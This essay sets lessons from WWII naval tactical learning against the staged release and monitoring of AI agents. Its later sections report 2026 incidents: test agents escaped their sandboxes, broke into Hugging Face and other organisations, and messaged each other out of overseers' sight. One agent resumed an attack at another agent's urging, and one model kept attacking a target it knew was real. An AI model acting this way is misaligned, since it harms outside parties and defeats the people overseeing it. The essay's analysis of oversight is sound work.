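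The results improved. Commander Frederick Moosbrugger won a clear victory at Vella Gulf in August 1943 with tactics Burke had developed, and in November Rear Admiral Stanton Merrill used CICs to coordinate a spread-out force at Empress Augusta Bay. In February 1944, off the Japanese base at Truk, Admiral Spruance detached two battleships, two heavy cruisers and four destroyers that had not trained together. They sank four Japanese ships, and only one destroyer escaped. Hone contrasts this group's performance with that of the hastily assembled groups off Guadalcanal, but the comparison overstates PAC-10's value, because two of the most powerful American battleships were chasing much smaller ships.

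The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Learning War*, a review of Hone's book, attributes the greater cohesion of 1943 to the arrival of more ships. PAC-10 probably also helped, since many of those ships had new crews who needed a common set of rules. The whole US Fleet adopted most of PAC-10's contents in February 1944, and a revision followed in May 1945.

### War games fed by convoy reports

The British used a simulation to interpret what was happening at sea. The Western Approaches Tactical Unit, based at the Liverpool headquarters that directed the Atlantic escorts, played both submarines and escorts. Its head, Captain Gilbert Roberts, had taught war gaming before the war, and most of his staff belonged to the Women's Royal Naval Service.

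*The Royal Navy and Organizational Learning* (Sloan, 2019) describes how Roberts asked returning escort captains what they did when a submarine torpedoed a ship at night. They talked about going to action stations and increasing speed, but Roberts decided that "really the answer was nothing."

The captains assumed that submarines fired from outside the ring of escorts. Roberts thought this unlikely, because the torpedoes ran about 5,400 yards and the escorts sailed up to 5,000 yards from the convoy. A German captain who wanted to be sure of a hit would get much closer. Roberts concluded that submarines entered the convoy from behind and fired from inside it. His unit's countermeasure was a maneuver called Raspberry, in which most of the escorts formed a line behind the convoy and swept the area with asdic.

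The unit tested and taught such maneuvers on a floor marked in ten-inch squares, each representing a nautical mile. Today I Found Out's *The Young War Gamers Who Changed the Course of WWII* describes how players commanding escorts looked through small holes in a screen. Staff drew the submarines' tracks in green chalk, which barely showed against the brown floor. Each side had two minutes to decide on a move.

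Convoy SC 104, in October 1942, shows how hard it was to judge the results. Submarines torpedoed six ships in one night, and the escorts carried out Raspberry. The destroyer Fame then found a submarine four miles behind the convoy, but it escaped. Fame sank a submarine two days later, but in the early afternoon and ahead of the convoy, so Raspberry had little to do with that. Sloan notes that monthly merchant ship losses fell from 120 that October to 31 a year later. Better radar, more aircraft and small escort carriers contributed, and nobody can isolate the unit's share of the decline.

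Carlson (2025), in *Western Approaches Tactical Unit*, doubts much of the usual story, which depends on memoirs that Roberts wrote more than 20 years later, in poor health. German records contradict the memoirs' claim that submarines did not fire from outside the escorts. Carlson also thinks Raspberry was adapted from a maneuver by Frederic Walker, an experienced escort commander. The navy canceled Raspberry in May 1943. Some German captains slipped between the escorts, as Lloyd and colleagues describe, so Roberts was probably right about some attacks but wrong to treat them as typical.

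In Carlson's view, the unit's real achievement was training. About 5,000 officers took its one-week course. Most escort captains were not career naval officers and had never studied anti-submarine warfare. Sloan cites a calculation by Patrick Blackett, the navy's director of operational research, that better performance by the weaker escort groups could have at least partly prevented about 60 percent of shipping losses. If so, teaching everyone an adequate response may have saved more ships than finding the best response.

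### Did the exercises teach the Navy to learn?

Hone argues that the prewar games and Fleet Problems prepared the Navy to learn in wartime. The games at Newport had no official solution, and the exercises encouraged junior commanders to try their own tactics. Admiral King had spent much of his career in this system, which helps explain why he was confident his officers would learn quickly.

The Strategy Bridge considers Hone's book important but says it sometimes exaggerates, uses few Japanese sources and omits the Atlantic. The shortage of Japanese sources matters because Hone's claim is partly about which side learned faster. The omission of the Atlantic matters because the British set up a successful training unit mid-war, even though their prewar exercises had largely ignored convoys. Good prewar exercises may help a navy learn in wartime, but they do not seem essential.

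A 1996 U.S. Naval Institute article is much harsher, arguing that the exercises concentrated on a decisive battle between battleships and used carriers for scouting. That criticism does not fit Saratoga's raid on the Panama Canal, but it is more accurate about the surface fleet, which had to work out small-group tactics in combat.

Many Allied sailors died during that learning, more than a thousand of them at Savo Island alone. Some branches also learned slowly. Submarines fought for 21 months before they had fully working torpedoes, and many of their captains had to unlearn habits from peacetime exercises.

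Hone writes that the Navy needed the setbacks of late 1942 to expose the flaws in its prewar methods, but this is doubtful for the problem that PAC-10 addressed. The Navy could have assembled ships from different commands at short notice in peacetime and given them a simple daytime task. This drill would have shown that the ships had no common plan, even though it would not have reproduced a night battle.

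### Releasing AI systems in stages

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a small number of users, then expands access if the results are good. Monitoring means recording what the model does and having people or software look for problems. Some evidence comes only from use, so Richard and colleagues call the decision to deploy AI agents "a continuing act" instead of a single approval.

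A small first stage of deployment can miss rare failures, as a test before release can. Suppose each use of a model has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. A stage of 10,000 uses has about a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem. A million uses would almost certainly reveal it, but would also produce about ten failures. That may be acceptable if the failures are wrong restaurant bookings, but not if they are wrong drug doses.

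Developers also need time to examine what they find. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The delay achieves little unless people spend it looking for problems. Two weeks could be enough to find a fault that shows up in ordinary tests, but is unlikely to reveal one that develops over months of use.

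### Agents that left their test environments

Two incidents disclosed in July 2026 showed that testing can cause harm outside a company. During cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of these agents were supposed to work separately, but the test became a multi-agent deployment that nobody had planned. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave each other messages, then shared discoveries and divided up the work. Some refused to take part. At least one stopped because it doubted that the attack was allowed, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead.

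OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Staff noticed unapproved messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. An alert on July 19 led to the discovery, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure two days later.

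OpenAI monitored many of its other systems but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is plausible but probably optimistic, because OpenAI's investigators had improved their monitoring after learning what to look for.

OpenAI paused some training and now requires monitoring of tests in which its stronger models use tools. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

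The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that within two days the company found six runs, the earliest from April, in which models had entered the real systems of three organizations. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner.

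Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 500 runs at random would have had only about a 2 percent chance of finding one of the six. Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The open connection was clearly the testers' mistake, but one older model continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real, which is harder to blame on the set-up. A newer research model stopped when it realized this. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

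### The European Commission's response

Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the European Commission was in talks with both companies by July 31. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web that Europe had learned of the OpenAI incident "from a corporate blog."

The Commission's new enforcement powers took effect on August 2. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes and cyber threats* (2026) reports that officials can request technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes. The Commission also opened confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations. These channels could have helped in May, when some OpenAI staff had seen the warning signs, but only if those staff had recognized the signs as serious.

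Outside testers have been slow to get access. Anthropic described its Mythos model's hacking abilities in April, but it was September before the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including tests like these. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a model after its release but not the tests in which these agents did damage.

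### How the two settings compare

AI systems can record their actions almost immediately, whereas a naval report had to travel by radio or ship. Yet warnings about AI agents did not always lead to much faster action:

| Problem | Early sign | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines attacking convoys at night | Autumn 1940 | Liverpool unit opened, January 1942 | About 15 months |
| American torpedoes running too deep | December 1941 | Bureau acknowledged the fault, August 1942 | About 7 months |
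| Captains overwhelmed by information | August 1942 | Order to set up CICs, November 1942 | About 3 months |
| OpenAI's agents exchanging messages | Late May 2026 | Staff began stopping the tests, July 19 | About 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's agents entering outside systems | April 2026 | Staff found the incidents, July 24 | About 3 months |

The table supports only a rough comparison, because the delays depend on what counts as an early sign and the responses differ in size. Still, Anthropic took two days to find its incidents once it looked, so most of the delay came from nobody having searched the records.

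Developers can reverse some harm more easily than a navy can. They can withdraw a model, restore a database or replace a stolen password, but they cannot make someone forget private information. Some damage also spreads before anyone can intervene. In one of Anthropic's cases, an agent published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour.

Copies of a model are likely to share its faults. In Anthropic's most serious incident, four runs of the same model all continued the attack. But a developer can correct every copy at once, while the Navy had to retrain its crews ship by ship. Nimitz's order also suggests trying several solutions in parallel. A developer could use different monitoring systems for different groups of users and compare what each one catches. Unlike the Navy, it could assign the groups at random.

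Nimitz received reports from the whole Pacific Fleet and could order changes on every ship. Nobody has that information and authority when agents belong to different companies, and Reid and colleagues find that control then depends more on shared rules and public infrastructure. Suppose an airline's agent keeps requesting a refund that a bank's agent keeps reversing. Each company's records would look ordinary, so someone would have to see both sets to recognize the loop.

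A shared reporting office could compare such records, but it would need more than victims' complaints. At least two of the three organizations in Anthropic's cases had not noticed the intrusions, so only the developer's own logs could have revealed them.
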